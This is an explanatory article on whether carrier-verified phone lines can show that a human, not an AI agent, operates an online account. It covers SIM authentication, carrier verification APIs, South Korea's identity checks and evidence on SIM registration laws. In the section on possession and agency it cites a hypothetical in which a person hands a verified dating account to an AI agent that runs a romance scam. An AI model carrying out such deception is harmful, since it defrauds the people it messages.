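# Carrier-anchored identity: can a verified phone line tell humans from AI agents?

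## What it means to anchor personhood in a phone line

Carrier-anchored identity is any online identity check that relies on a mobile phone company's assurance about a phone line or the person whose name is on it. Its most familiar form is the phone number a website asks for at sign-up. Google, for example, sometimes requires one to open an account. Its help page *Verify your account* gives the reason as to "confirm you're a real person"; in an older wording, Google asked people to prove "you're not a robot". Google sends a code to the number by text message or reads it out in a call, and the user types it in. Google treats a correct code as a sign that a human is there.

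Google caps the number of accounts that each phone number can create. On the same page, it suggests that anyone who reaches the cap borrow a number from a friend or relative. People who choose the call can also use a home landline. So Google learns that whoever is signing up can, at that moment, get hold of a message sent to some phone, but it does not ask whose phone it is.

That gap matters more now that AI agents, which are AI systems that act online by themselves, can open and run accounts. Carriers and some governments offer a stronger phone check that combines the carrier's confirmation of the line with a state-issued document identifying its owner.

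### Carriers, SIMs and registration

A carrier is a company that provides mobile phone service, including resellers that run on another company's network. Each line has a SIM, which is either a chip in the phone or a downloadable profile called an eSIM. The SIM holds a secret key that the network uses to recognise the line. The subscriber is the person whose name the carrier has on file for the line, and may not be the person holding the phone.

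Whether a carrier has a customer's name on file depends on how the customer pays. Someone with a monthly contract usually goes through a credit check and leaves personal details for billing. A prepaid customer buys credit in advance, so the carrier has no reason of its own to know who they are, as the campaign group Privacy International points out. Prepaid lines made up 72% of mobile subscriptions worldwide at the end of 2020, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* by the GSMA, the carriers' trade body. Privacy International gives the share as 94% in Africa, 50% in Europe and 21% in North America. For most of the world's lines, then, the carrier has a verified name only where a government has required one.

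SIM registration laws require carriers to record, and sometimes verify, a buyer's identity before the SIM works. These laws have spread quickly. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, counted around 90 countries with one in 2016 (*Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users*) and 147 in 2018 (*Access to Mobile Services*), though some of that increase may reflect better counting. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* lists 157 governments in early 2021. The newest figures are "some 160", from a GSMA page last edited in October 2025, and "over 160", from a 2024/25 survey by Comparitech, a technology review site.

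All of these totals are approximate. Samoa and the Bahamas appear on both of Privacy International's lists, the one of countries with a law and the one of countries without. Malta is on the list of countries with a law in 2021, yet Cullen International's *19 EU countries mandate the registration of prepaid customers* (2025) has Malta's law as a pending proposal. (That study found a duty to register prepaid customers in 19 of the 28 European countries it covered.)

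The laws also vary widely in what they require. Of the 147 countries in the 2018 count, only 16 let carriers check a customer's document against a central government database, and 11 required a biometric check such as a fingerprint. Comparitech now finds biometric requirements in just over 35 countries. A "registered" line can therefore mean anything from a face matched to a national database to a form that nobody checked.

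Some SIM registration requirements have been reversed. Romania's Constitutional Court struck down a registration law in 2020, for the second time, and Mauritius withdrew its requirement in December 2024. Comparitech lists 28 countries and territories with no requirement, including Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In 2026 most of the movement was towards stricter rules:

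- Indonesia made biometric checks compulsory for registering a SIM, according to Biometric Update's *Indonesia mandates biometric SIM registration*.
- Mexico began linking every line, prepaid or contract, to an official ID, in stages set by the last digit of the number. Telecompaper's *Mexico begins latest phase of mobile line registration process* gives 15 August as the deadline for prepaid numbers ending in 0.
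- Papua New Guinea was completing rules that tie each SIM to SevisPass, its digital ID, with a 12-month transition, as Macdonald (2026), in *PNG finalizes rules linking SIM cards to SevisPass digital ID*, reported in October.
- India went a step further and tied online accounts to the SIM. From 1 January, The Sentinel's *No SIM, No Service* reports, apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram will stop working on a device that has no active registered SIM in it.

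Even the United States, which has no rule requiring identity checks for phone customers, may adopt one. On 30 April its telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), proposed that phone companies verify a customer's name, address and government ID before switching on service. The stated aim is to stop illegal calls.

### Counting people

Having a person's name on file does not show how many accounts they have. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by running many accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots filed nearly 18 million comments when the FCC consulted the public in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, which governed how internet providers treat traffic.

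The proposed defence is proof of personhood, meaning evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has not already been counted. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford (2020) sharply distinguishes personhood from identity, which consists of attributes that tell people apart, such as name, nationality or education. An online vote requires none of these attributes, only assurance that each voter is a human being and votes once. Ford sets four goals for any proof of personhood: nearly everyone can take part, all participants count equally, nobody can get in by forgery or theft, and nobody has to give up their privacy. Someone who has lost every document they own, or even their memory, should still be able to prove their personhood again.

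Adler and colleagues, from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and elsewhere, turn the idea into a specification. Their personhood credential is a digital credential certifying that the holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. The holder enrols once and can then prove to any website that they hold a valid credential without showing the credential itself. A government, for example, could offer one to each holder of a tax number.

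The first is a limit on how many credentials each person can hold. An issuer aims to give each person only one, so it needs an effective check at enrolment on whether someone has already enrolled. It also needs expiry dates or periodic re-checks, so that a stolen or sold credential does not work indefinitely for its new owner. The limit applies per issuer, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that nobody depends on a single gatekeeper. They accept that a person might then hold a handful of credentials, and consider keeping the number small and bounded enough to stop deception at scale.

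The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. If one person uses a credential on a political forum and on a dating site, each site sees a different pseudonym. Even if the sites and the issuer all pool their records, the sites cannot discover that they share a user, and the issuer cannot trace where the credential was used. The forum can still recognise a second sign-up with the same credential, so it can refuse duplicate accounts and keep out people it has banned.

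The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", says the co-author Tobin South in MIT News' *3 Questions*, referring to the American office that issues driving licences. Enrolment need not happen face to face, because a passport holder has already gone through the necessary in-person steps. This makes a registered phone line look attractive. A customer who shows a passport to buy a SIM has done something close to enrolling, and billions of people already carry registered SIMs.

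### Possession, identity, uniqueness and agency

Four different facts tend to run together when a site says that it has "verified" a user by phone.

Possession means controlling the line. A person who borrows a friend's number to pass Google's phone verification possesses it for as long as it takes to read the code.

Identity means that the carrier has the right name for the line's owner. A person can possess a line registered to someone else, because people pass phones and SIMs around. In 2020 Tanzania charged the comedian Idris Sultan with failing to register a SIM card that had previously belonged to another person and was still in that person's name.

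Uniqueness means that a site counts each person once. Uganda allows ten SIM cards per national ID, according to Comparitech, so one person there can legally hold ten lines and open ten accounts on a site that permits one account per number, even though the carrier has identified that person correctly each time.

Agency means that the person is the one acting. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who honestly proves their personhood to a dating site, gets one account, and hands it to an AI agent with instructions to run a romance scam. The account is human-backed, because a real, unique person is accountable for it, but it is not human-operated, because the AI agent writes the messages.

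### The argument and its critics

Carriers make their claim mostly in terms of fraud prevention. In Deutsche Telekom's *Mobile Identity Is No Longer a Product* (2026), Ivan Marjanovic-Zulim writes that mobile identity is becoming the internet's "trust layer" and that carriers have signals fraudsters find extremely hard to manipulate, such as who owns a SIM and how long a number has been in use. Aduna, a joint venture of the equipment maker Ericsson and twelve carriers, is bringing number verification to the three largest US networks. The carrier confirms over its own network which number a device is using, so the user has no code to type. Aduna expects the check to counter AI-driven identity theft, according to Telecompaper's *Aduna progresses phone number-based user security with major US mobile carriers*. Aduna's chief executive, Anthony Bartolo, calls the mobile number "one of your most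 secure digital passports" in an announcement that J-Stories carried. Infobip, a communications firm that sells such checks on carriers' behalf, describes the SIM as "the trust anchor".

Governments usually justify registration as a way to fight crime, but some now also cite online trust. Indonesia's communication minister, Meutya Hafid, called the new biometric rule a critical step to safeguard digital trust.

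These statements claim less than Google's help page does. The carriers say that a line is genuine and in the right hands; the websites add that a human being is therefore present. None of them sets out the reasoning in full. To get from a phone check to the conclusion that a distinct human being is operating an account, one needs five premises:

1. The check shows that a device holds the line.
2. The carrier has the line on file under the name of a real person, correctly identified.
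3. That person, and no impostor, holds the line now.
4. Each person can get only a few lines, and so only a few accounts.
5. That person is the one acting.

A site that makes the check compulsory needs two further conditions to hold:

6. Nearly everyone can get a line.
7. Using the line in this way does not expose them, whether to tracking or to reprisals.

The conditions serve a different purpose from the premises. If many people cannot get a line, the check may still be right about everyone who passes it, but it shuts out other humans.

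Few sites need all five premises. An online marketplace that wants someone to be accountable for a seller's account needs only premises 1 to 3. An opinion poll that must not count anyone twice also needs premise 4. Only a service that promises users that they are talking to a human, such as a dating site, needs premise 5.

Critics dispute different premises, and few reject the phone check outright. Adler and colleagues object mainly to premise 4. Requiring phone numbers at sign-up reduces some duplicate accounts, but they argue that the numbers are not "scarce enough" to show that one user is distinct from the next. They also think a texted code is weak evidence that someone has a physical device, since tools exist for acquiring virtual numbers and handling messages through them. Ford similarly rules out phone numbers as a basis for equal votes because people with money can buy more of them.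 Premise 5 is a difficulty for personhood credentials too, as the example of the dating account shows. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, but respond that one deceptive account does far less damage than thousands.

At least one carrier implicitly doubts premise 3. Deutsche Telekom lists a service that detects SIM swaps, in which an attacker moves a victim's number to a SIM that the attacker controls. The service would be unnecessary if numbers always stayed with their owners.

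More surprisingly, the GSMA, the carriers' trade body, opposes compulsory SIM registration even though it promotes phone-based identity checks. It warns that a badly designed mandate could create an underground market in stolen or fraudulently registered SIMs, which bears on premise 2, and could exclude refugees and others who lack the required documents, which bears on condition 6. The position is partly self-interested, since carriers would do much of the work of registering customers and would lose those who could not comply. The opposition is still awkward for governments because they rely on the industry to run the registers.

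Privacy International challenges the two conditions most strongly. It estimates that roughly a billion people have no valid government ID, and argues that registration makes it easier for authorities to track journalists, human rights defenders and minorities. The American proposal has revived the same worry in a country that never had a register. Cox (2026), in *FCC Wants to Kill Burner Phones*, singles out survivors of domestic abuse, who can have good reason to keep their name and address out of phone company records.

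## How a carrier vouches for the person behind a phone

Premise 1 is that a phone check shows which device holds the line. It is the best supported of the five premises because it rests on a calculation that the SIM performs when a phone connects to its network. How strong the evidence is for a website depends on which check it uses. Some checks use the SIM's calculation, while others only look something up in the carrier's customer records.

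### The SIM's challenge and response

The SIM's secret key is a long number, and the carrier keeps a copy in its database, as *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018) describes. To check that a phone has the key, the carrier sends it a problem that only a holder of the key can solve. This way the phone doesn't have to send the key itself, which anyone listening to the radio signal could copy.

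*Bridging the Security Gap* (2025) and *The impact of quantum computing on real-world security* (2019) set out the exchange for 5G networks:

1. The phone identifies its subscription, and the carrier looks up the matching key, K.
2. The carrier generates a random number, R, and calculates from K and R the reply that it expects. It also calculates a proof that it holds K itself. The proof contains a sequence number.
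3. The network sends R and the proof to the phone, which passes them to the SIM.
4. The SIM uses its own copy of K to check the proof and the sequence number. A fake network without the key fails on the proof. An old challenge that someone has recorded and sent again fails on the sequence number.
5. If both are in order, the SIM calculates its reply from K and R. The phone processes this reply further and sends the result to the network.
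6. The network compares the result with the expected reply. If the two agree, the line has authenticated itself, and both sides now share fresh keys.

K is never sent over the air, and because R changes every time, a recorded reply is useless later. Even a network hosting another carrier's customer receives in advance only a hash of the expected reply, a scrambled form that lets it recognise a correct reply but not produce one.

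An eavesdropper who has recorded R and the reply could try one key after another until one produces the same reply, but the key is too long for this to be practical. The 5G standard requires 128 or 256 bits, according to the copy of its text in iTecSpec's *6.2 Key hierarchy, key derivation, and distribution scheme*. Even 128 bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a machine trying a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

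Copying a SIM requires getting the key out of the chip or the carrier's systems. In 2025 the research firm Security Explorations broke into an eSIM chip that ran software from a company called Kigen, and extracted the certificate and private key that identify a genuine chip to carriers. With these it downloaded eSIM profiles, which contain the secret keys, in readable form from carriers including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile, according to Security Explorations' *eSIM security*. The firm also cloned an eSIM from Orange Poland, and calls and messages then went to the clone instead of the original phone, SecurityWeek reported.

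Kigen replied that an attacker needs physical access to a chip whose management keys are public and must force it into a test mode, which not every product has. It added that the affected product was a variant for developers. The Hacker News' *eSIM Vulnerability* (2025) reports this reply and notes that the GSMA now recommends checking an application's code before installing it on such a chip. The need for physical access gives limited protection, since attackers can use their own chip and the stolen certificate then works on other people's profiles. Still, the attack took specialists, and a criminal who wants one particular person's number has easier options, such as persuading the carrier's staff to move it to another SIM.

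### SMS codes

Websites cannot send challenges to a SIM directly, so they rely on the carrier to do it or on something the carrier delivers to the line. The GSMA's Open Gateway programme aims to make carriers' answers work the same way everywhere, and CAMARA, an open project at the Linux Foundation, writes the specification for each type of query. *Telecom Identity Verification in 2026* (Shabeer, 2026) reports that 86 carrier groups with 80% of the world's mobile connections backed the programme in March 2026. Deployment is much more limited, with a little over 300 commercial launches across 20 types of query and 65 markets.

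The oldest and most widespread check is the SMS code. As with Google's codes, anyone who gets hold of the message can pass the check, although CAMARA's *OTPValidation API description* calls a correct code proof that the user possesses the number.

*The Promise of Phone Number Silent Authentication APIs*, a white paper from Meta (Singh, Naveh and colleagues, 2026), lists the main ways to get a texted code without having the SIM. Text messages travel unencrypted through a series of intermediaries, some of which store the codes and leak them. Attackers can divert messages by abusing SS7, the signalling system that phone networks use to route traffic. They can also set up a fake website that gets users to type in their codes. Some people sell the codes that arrive on their lines.

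SMS codes therefore give only weak support to premise 1. The SIM's calculation protects the line, but it no longer protects the code once a person or a program can read it.

### Number verification

Number verification works without the code. In *Number Verification 0.4.0-wip*, the French carrier Orange's edition of the CAMARA specification, the check runs over mobile data. An app's mobile data passes through the carrier's network, so the carrier can tell which line each connection belongs to. It gives the service a token that stands for that line. The service returns the token with the number the user claimed, and the carrier replies "true" or "false". The carrier can also send the line's number to the service, which then does the comparison itself.

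Because the check uses no code, a fake website cannot collect one and an intermediary cannot leak one. For this reason, CAMARA's *Number Verification* presents the check as a stronger signal of possession than a text message. A cloned SIM holds the same key as the original and gives the same replies, so a "true" result cannot by itself rule out a clone. Orange's claim that it can confirm that a SIM is not "spoofed or cloned" is therefore too strong.

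The larger practical problem is Wi-Fi. When a phone reaches the internet through a home router, it does not use the carrier's data network, so the carrier has no connection to recognise. Singh and colleagues estimate that this excludes about 50% of users, depending on the country. Meta tried switching phones to mobile data automatically and asking users to switch by hand, but neither helped much.

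A newer method also works over Wi-Fi. It uses TS.43, a GSMA specification whose main purpose is to tell phones which services, such as Wi-Fi calling, their subscription includes. In the latest version, GSMA's *Service Entitlement Configuration* (2026), software built into the phone contacts a server at the carrier over any internet connection. The server sends the SIM the same kind of challenge as the mobile network does. If the reply is right, the carrier issues a temporary token that is valid only for specified queries. The phone passes the token to the app, which never handles the SIM's own credentials, and the app's company exchanges it with the carrier for the phone number.

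TS.43 prefers the SIM's challenge and response, but it also lets the carrier verify a number by an SMS code or a login to the customer's account. The GSMA notes that a login and password do not show that the right device is making the request. CAMARA's rules for the mobile-data version exclude both SMS codes and logins. A service that gets a "true" from its carrier therefore needs to know which method produced it, because only some of the methods involve the SIM.

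### The 2026 roll-outs

The Wi-Fi method moved into wide commercial use this year. More than 50 carriers were already running TS.43 by mid-2025, though not necessarily for number verification, according to a GSMA presentation (2025). In July 2026 Aduna launched its check with AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. Le Maistre (2026) reports in *US telcos unite around Aduna anti-fraud breakthrough* that the product overcomes earlier limits related to phones' operating systems and network type. A month later Glide, an authentication company, began offering a SIM-based replacement for SMS codes on the same three networks, according to *Glide brings SIM-based authentication to all major US carriers* (Jadhav, 2026). At the end of August Infobip launched a product for carriers to resell that works over both mobile data and Wi-Fi, according to *Infobip launches SIM-based number verification for operators* (Lagonsin,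 2026).

Meta wants the whole industry to adopt the check. Singh and colleagues propose that most carriers worldwide support it by mid-2027 and that it largely replace SMS codes after that. The motive is cost as well as security. Senders pay for every text message, even if the user never finishes signing up, and fraudsters make money by triggering codes to premium-rate numbers. Under Meta's preferred scheme, a company pays only for checks that succeed.

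The best evidence so far is about convenience. According to a GSMA analysis that Shabeer summarises, Meta reported that 80% to 95% of number verifications succeeded, compared with 60% to 75% of SMS codes in the best markets. Number verification couldn't reach about half of users, so the higher figure presumably covers only the attempts that could run. Shabeer also points out that more completed sign-ups would show less friction, but that a fall in fraud would need separate evidence. Airtel, an Indian carrier that launched a similar service in October, gave no figure for fraud.

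Number verification also removes the user's only task, which was to read a code and type it in. Software can do both, so this was never good proof of a human being, but it did require someone or something to act. CAMARA's specification forbids any interaction with the user, and the SIM authenticates the phone regardless of what is happening on the screen. The new checks therefore give better evidence that the device holds the line, but no evidence that a person is present.

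### What the carrier's records add

Number verification checks which SIM holds a number now, so an attacker who has just moved the number to their own SIM will pass. Singh and colleagues rate silent checks as resistant to SIM swaps, but their rating depends on extra signals tied to the physical phone, which the carrier's answer about the number does not include.

Carriers offer a separate query to fill this gap. In Orange's *SIM Swap 1.0.0*, a service can ask for the date of the last swap or whether one has happened within a given number of hours. Vonage, a communications company that resells the query, accepts any period up to 2,400 hours (100 days) and uses 240 hours by default. An attacker who waits eleven days gets past the default. CAMARA also counts many innocent events as swaps, including starting a new subscription, adding a second SIM for the same number and keeping a number when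 moving to another carrier. A "yes" is therefore a reason to look more closely at the account, but it doesn't prove theft.

A service can also send the carrier a user's name, address or date of birth to compare with its file on the subscriber. The carrier answers "true" or "false" for each detail and returns no personal data, according to CAMARA's *KnowYourCustomer Match API Description*. Orange's *Know Your Customer Match 0.2.1* adds an optional score from 0 to 100 for details that nearly match, and some carriers also require the number of the customer's identity document. A match shows that the two records agree, but someone who gave a false name when buying the SIM and repeats it at sign-up will also match. The reliability of the answer therefore depends on the carrier's original check of the customer, which is premise 2.

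CAMARA's *Know Your Customer Tenure* lets a service check whether a number has been with its current subscriber since a given date. The carrier answers yes or no and may add whether the line is prepaid, monthly or a business line, as in Telefónica's *Tenure API*. The check is based on the idea that fraudsters tend to use new numbers. But CAMARA describes tenure both as time with the current subscriber and as time with the current carrier, so a person who has had the same number for fifteen years but changed carrier last month could be mistaken for a new subscriber. For privacy reasons, Orange's *KYC Tenure* looks back no more than 30 days.

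GSMA's *Age Assurance* describes a related service that helps websites check ages. The carrier "does not directly verify an end user's age" but supplies signals from its data. If a teenager borrows a parent's phone, those signals describe the parent.

### One sign-up, written out

Suppose Elena Robles wants to sell furniture on an online marketplace. She installs its app and, on mobile data, types in her name, postcode and phone number. The marketplace uses all four queries, and the table shows what passes between it and her carrier. In the table, the first two queries have Vonage's published field names, and the rest is described in words.

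| Check | The marketplace sends | The carrier returns |
|---|---|---|
| Number verification | a token for the connection, and `"phoneNumber": "+34123456789"` | `"devicePhoneNumberVerified": true` |
| Recent SIM swap | `"phoneNumber": "+34123456789", "maxAge": 240` | `"swapped": false` |
| Match with records | the number, the surname "Robles" and her postcode | surname: false, score 96; postcode: true |
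| Age of contract | the number and the date 1 December 2025 | true; monthly contract |

The surname fails because a shop assistant once typed it as "Robels". The score of 96 comes from the Jaro-Winkler formula, which CAMARA uses by default. The formula first averages three fractions. The first two are the shares of letters in each name that also occur in roughly the same place in the other, here 6/6 and 6/6. The third is the share of those letters that are in the right order, which is 5/6 because the swapped "l" and "e" count as one error. The average is 0.944. For each opening letter the names share, up to four, the formula then adds a tenth of the gap between the average and 1. "Robles" and "Robels" share three, which gives 0.944 + 0.3 × 0.056, or about 0.96. The marketplace decides whether that is close enough, and most people would say it is.

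The marketplace now has good reason to think that the phone in use has the number +34123456789, that nobody has moved the number to a new SIM in the past ten days, and that the carrier has had someone with nearly that name on file for at least a year. This helps the marketplace know whom to pursue if the furniture never arrives.

It has learned nothing about who filled in the form. Every value in the table would be the same if Elena's brother had picked up her phone and typed in her details, or if she had told an AI agent running on the phone to open the account and write the listings. Adding a fifth or sixth query from the GSMA's list would not help. One of them, for example, checks whether the number has moved to a different handset in the last 30 days, which is another fact about the line. Premise 1 holds up well when the SIM itself has responded, but premise 5 is about a person, and all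 the queries return facts about a line or a record.

### South Korea's identity checks

South Korea has the closest existing equivalent of a personhood credential from a phone company. From 2007, any website with more than 100,000 daily users had to verify their real names, which people did by entering their national identity number, called a resident registration number. Phone checks replaced this method after a 2011 data protection law, according to Asia Society's *Mobile Phone Verification*. Carriers could verify identity because customers already needed a resident number to open a monthly contract.

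Today the three big carriers, SK Telecom, KT and LG U+, all do this work as official identity verification agencies, according to the Korea Internet & Security Agency's *Briefing on the regular audit of identity verification agencies* (February 2026). Digital Today's *New identity verification agency designation process launched* reports that there are 23 such agencies, including banks, card issuers and credit bureaus. KT also covers customers of the many resellers on its network, which Travel Wallet lists in the consent text it shows users.

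KISA's *How to use phone-based identity verification* (2023) shows, screen by screen, how a user completes the check on a website. The user chooses a carrier and enters their name, phone number and the first seven digits of their resident number, which give the date of birth and a code for sex and century. The user then types in an SMS code or approves the request in PASS, the carriers' app.

What the website gets back is more than the yes or no of a CAMARA query. It can include a name and a date of birth, along with one or both of two identifiers:

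- **Connecting information (CI)** is the user's resident number after irreversible encryption, according to the official definition in the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission's *Standards for the generation and processing of connecting information* (2026). It exists so that different services can link their records of the same person, and it is the same everywhere.
- **Duplicate sign-up information (DI)** differs from one service to the next. One shop can use it to notice that a person already has an account there, but two shops cannot use it to find the customers they have in common.

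NICE, a credit bureau that connects websites to the system, makes the DI compulsory and the CI optional in its *Application for connecting and duplicate sign-up information* (2026). It also requires each website to complete a security checklist, which covers whether anyone could alter the verified name or date of birth on the way to the sign-up page. Such a flaw in the website's code can undermine a correct check by the carrier.

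The DI works much like the separate pseudonym for each site in Adler and colleagues' personhood credential. It derives from the resident number, not the phone line, so it avoids a weakness of ordinary phone checks: someone with three phones still has one DI at each shop. The carrier supplies only the evidence that the user has the phone. The limit of one DI per person at each shop comes from the state's population register, so a country without such a register could not copy the system by improving its phone checks.

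The system protects privacy much less than their design does. The agency takes part in every check, so it can see which services a person joins, and services can use the CI to match their records. Regulators restrict the CI's use. KISA's *A guide to the processing and protection of connecting information* (2025) covers when a company may create or use a CI, and in April 2026 the commission approved 75 operators to do so, according to Digital Today's *Korea Broadcasting Media Communications Commission approves 75 CI generation processing operators* (2026).

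The system also doesn't establish who is acting. Someone with the owner's unlocked phone can complete the SMS version of the check if they know the owner's name and the start of the resident number. New rules will add a face comparison when someone opens a line, replaces a SIM, transfers a number, changes a name or switches to a new handset, according to Commsrisk, whose list does not include signing up on a website.

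## What mandatory SIM registration has achieved

Premise 2 is that the carrier has registered the line to a real, correctly identified person. Registration laws are meant to ensure this. Brazil, Germany and Switzerland introduced the first ones in 2003, so there are more than twenty years of experience to judge them by. But most of the debate about these laws is over whether they reduce crime, which is a separate question from whether the registered names are correct.

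A registration law can reduce crime, help solve more crimes, and produce an accurate register. Only an accurate register supports premise 2, and it may not come with the other two results. Crime might not fall even if every name is correct, because scammers use foreign SIMs or equipment that sends texts without a SIM. Crime could also fall while the register is full of mistakes, if the trouble of registering deters casual offenders.

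The crime figures are still relevant because governments use them to justify registration, and because a police investigation is one of the few occasions when somebody checks whether the registered person is the one using the line.

### The evidence on crime

The GSMA wrote in *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) that there was no evidence that registration reduces crime, and it repeated this in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016). It still has almost the same sentence in its current policy handbook, where it calls the link between registration and lower crime "perceived but unproven".

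Repeating the claim adds less evidence than it seems to. In 2013 the GSMA relied on a report about Africa from the German economic institute DIW and a 2006 survey of wealthy countries, and its handbook now refers readers only to the GSMA's own papers. The GSMA also represents carriers, which have commercial reasons to dislike registration. But Krishnakumar, who doesn't share that interest, reached a similar conclusion in the law article *Missed Connections?*. The article found that nearly all governments with such laws justify them by security or law enforcement, but offer largely anecdotal evidence. It adds that no public evidence shows that anonymous prepaid phones do more harm than registered ones.

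A lack of evidence that the laws work does not show that they fail. Testing their effect would require a comparison group. Suppose that scam calls fall from 1,000 to 800 a month after a country introduces registration, and from 1,000 to 850 in a similar country without a law. Registration might then explain only 50 of the 200-call drop, because calls fell by 150 without it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if scam calls would otherwise have followed the same trend in both countries, so researchers usually check that they did in the years before the law. Neither the GSMA nor Krishnakumar cites a study of this kind.

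The study would also have to count the right crimes, because registration can only deter offenders who need a local phone line, for example to make extortion calls or send scam texts. Total crime is too broad because it includes burglaries, and "cybercrime" usually includes account hacking, which can be done without a SIM. Police counts also depend on how many victims report crimes and how many officers are there to record them.

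In December 2019 China began requiring SIM buyers to have their faces scanned, in addition to showing an identity card and being photographed (Fortune, 2019). By early October 2020 police had recorded more than 155,000 cases of telephone and internet fraud that year, two thirds more than a year before, according to Caixin Global's *Cops Deactivate Scam-Linked Phone Numbers, Bar Thousands From Getting New Ones* (2020). The increase doesn't prove that the face scans failed, because people did far more online during the pandemic and many older SIMs were still in use.

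The arrest figures are a little more informative. Arrests in those cases also rose by two thirds from the year before, to 145,000, so the number of arrests per case stayed at about 0.9. If the scans had made callers much easier to find, that ratio should have gone up. That same October the government began a national campaign against people who open many accounts at once and carrier employees who help them.

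### Mexico's two registers

Mexico has tried mandatory SIM registration twice. It introduced the first register in 2009 and repealed it three years later. According to the GSMA, the Mexican Senate's reasons for the repeal included a rise in crime, which critics of registration often cite. Between 2009 and 2010, the number of extortion calls recorded daily rose by 40% and kidnappings rose by 8%.

These numbers have the same weakness as any government's success story, since nobody knows how much extortion would have risen without the register. The Senate's other reasons tell more about premise 2 because they concern how the register worked:

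- The law assumed that criminals would use SIMs registered to themselves or their accomplices.
- Carriers sold SIMs through thousands of distributors and agents, who could not always check what customers told them.
- People had no incentive to update their details when these changed, so the records went out of date.
- A false entry could lead police to accuse a victim of identity theft.

The law may also have encouraged people to steal phones, register SIMs fraudulently or bring in unregistered ones from abroad. By this account, the 2009 register failed both parts of premise 2, because nobody could be sure that a name was right at registration or still right a year later.

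The current register, which took effect in January 2026, tries to fix the first of these faults. It ties each line to the owner's CURP, an individual code in the national population register, so there is now a state record to compare the customer's details with. It is meant to combat crimes such as telephone extortion, according to Gutiérrez (2026) in *Las telefónicas están diseñadas para conectar, no para suspender millones de líneas*.

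In mid-June the official deadline was about a month away, but the telecommunications regulator, the CRT, then postponed it in stages according to the last digit of the phone number. The first mass suspension, of lines ending in 0, came in August, and news reports disagree about its size. El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión’ en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026) puts it at a little over 2.5 million lines, while Gutiérrez gives 4.4 million.

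The lower figure is easier to trust because anyone can recalculate it. The CRT counted 12,268,608 lines in the group and 9,675,589 linked by 19 August, which leaves 2,593,019, or 21%. Neither article explains the higher figure. It may be the number of lines still unlinked when the deadline passed, but that would mean 1.8 million lines were linked within a few days. The CRT expected to reconnect about 2.6 million lines soon afterwards, which also fits the lower figure.

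Some owners had forgotten to register, some objected to handing over their data, and some had probably stopped using the line, so neither number is a count of criminals' phones. Others may have tried to register and failed. Telcel, which has 53.8% of the country's lines, admitted faults in its registration platform, and employees of AT&T and Movistar also described technical problems. Suspension removes lines with no name attached but does not check the names on the remaining lines.

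Those names did not always come from the customer. Gutiérrez (2026) reports in *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* that on 21 May the CRT allowed Movistar and Izzi to link contract lines using data they already held. Customers of these carriers and of AT&T then complained of messages confirming links they had never requested. Many of these links are probably correct, because contract customers give their details for billing. But the procedure gives customers no chance to object beforehand that someone else, such as a daughter, uses the line.

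By 5 December carriers had linked 107,828,727 lines, more than Mexico's 103.2 million mobile phone users, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026). The register may still be incomplete, because many people have more than one line. If the other nine digits are as common as 0, Mexico has at least 123 million lines, so at most 88% of them are linked. If the August group contained only prepaid numbers, the true share is lower. The total also doesn't show how many lines are linked to someone other than the person using them.

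The staggered deadlines offer an unusually good way to measure the effect on extortion, which counts of linked lines don't measure either. The last digit of a phone number has nothing to do with its owner's honesty, so numbers ending in 0 should differ from numbers with a later deadline only in the date registration became compulsory. If victims' complaints include the caller's number, researchers could compare extortion calls from the two groups in the weeks between their deadlines. Extortionists might switch to numbers that were not yet due, which would make the register look more effective than it is, so the comparison would show failure more reliably than success.

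### The Philippines: from success story to repair

When President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed the Philippine SIM Registration Act in 2022, he promised that it would give police the tools to solve crimes committed with SIMs and act as a strong deterrent, Privacy International reports. The law applied to a country with about 120 million mobile users, 95% of them on prepaid SIMs, according to the Inquirer's *PNP: ‘More teeth’ vs online crimes with SIM card law*. Critics such as Agham, a group of scientists and activists, predicted that the law would miss the criminal groups and punish ordinary people who failed to register.

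In January 2024, the police's Anti-Cybercrime Group reported that cybercrime had fallen 42.9% since August 2023, shortly after carriers cut off unregistered SIMs. Its director, Sidney Hernia, called the fall "a direct outcome of the deactivation process", according to Manila Bulletin's *SIM registration works, PNP records 42.9% reduction in cybercrime after full implementation* (2024).

The percentage is a mistake. The police divided the later number of cases by the earlier one, and 6,385 is 42.9% *of* 14,893. The fall between the two totals is 57.1%, but that is misleading too, because one period has seven months and the other has five. The fair comparison is by month:

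| Period in 2023 | Cases | Months | Cases per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 14,893 | 7 | 2,128 |
| August to December | 6,385 | 5 | 1,277 |

Cases per month fell by 40%, close to the figure the police published. The disconnection of millions of SIMs could plausibly explain the drop, but the police had no comparison group and only five months of data, and their count includes offences that don't require a SIM.

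Later evidence does not suggest a lasting improvement. The pollster Social Weather Stations asks Filipino families whether anyone in the household has been a victim of cybercrime in the past six months, so its results do not depend on victims going to the police. In June 2026, 8% said yes, up from 5.8% in March and the highest share it has recorded, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Cybercrime victimization hits record 8% as lawmaker seeks easier reporting* (2026). Over the same period, the share of families who had suffered conventional crimes such as robbery fell from 12.3% to 10%. The cybercrime question covers cyberbullying and hacked accounts as well as scams, and the poll cannot show what would have happened without the law. But a record high is hard to reconcile with the idea that registration solved the problem in 2023.

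The police no longer make that claim. In late August 2026, the Anti-Cybercrime Group complained that almost all recent cybercrime cases still involved SIM cards (Sampang, 2026, *DICT mulls fewer valid IDs for SIM registration*). This would be encouraging if the register were accurate, because the police would have a name in nearly every case, but they asked for changes to the law instead.

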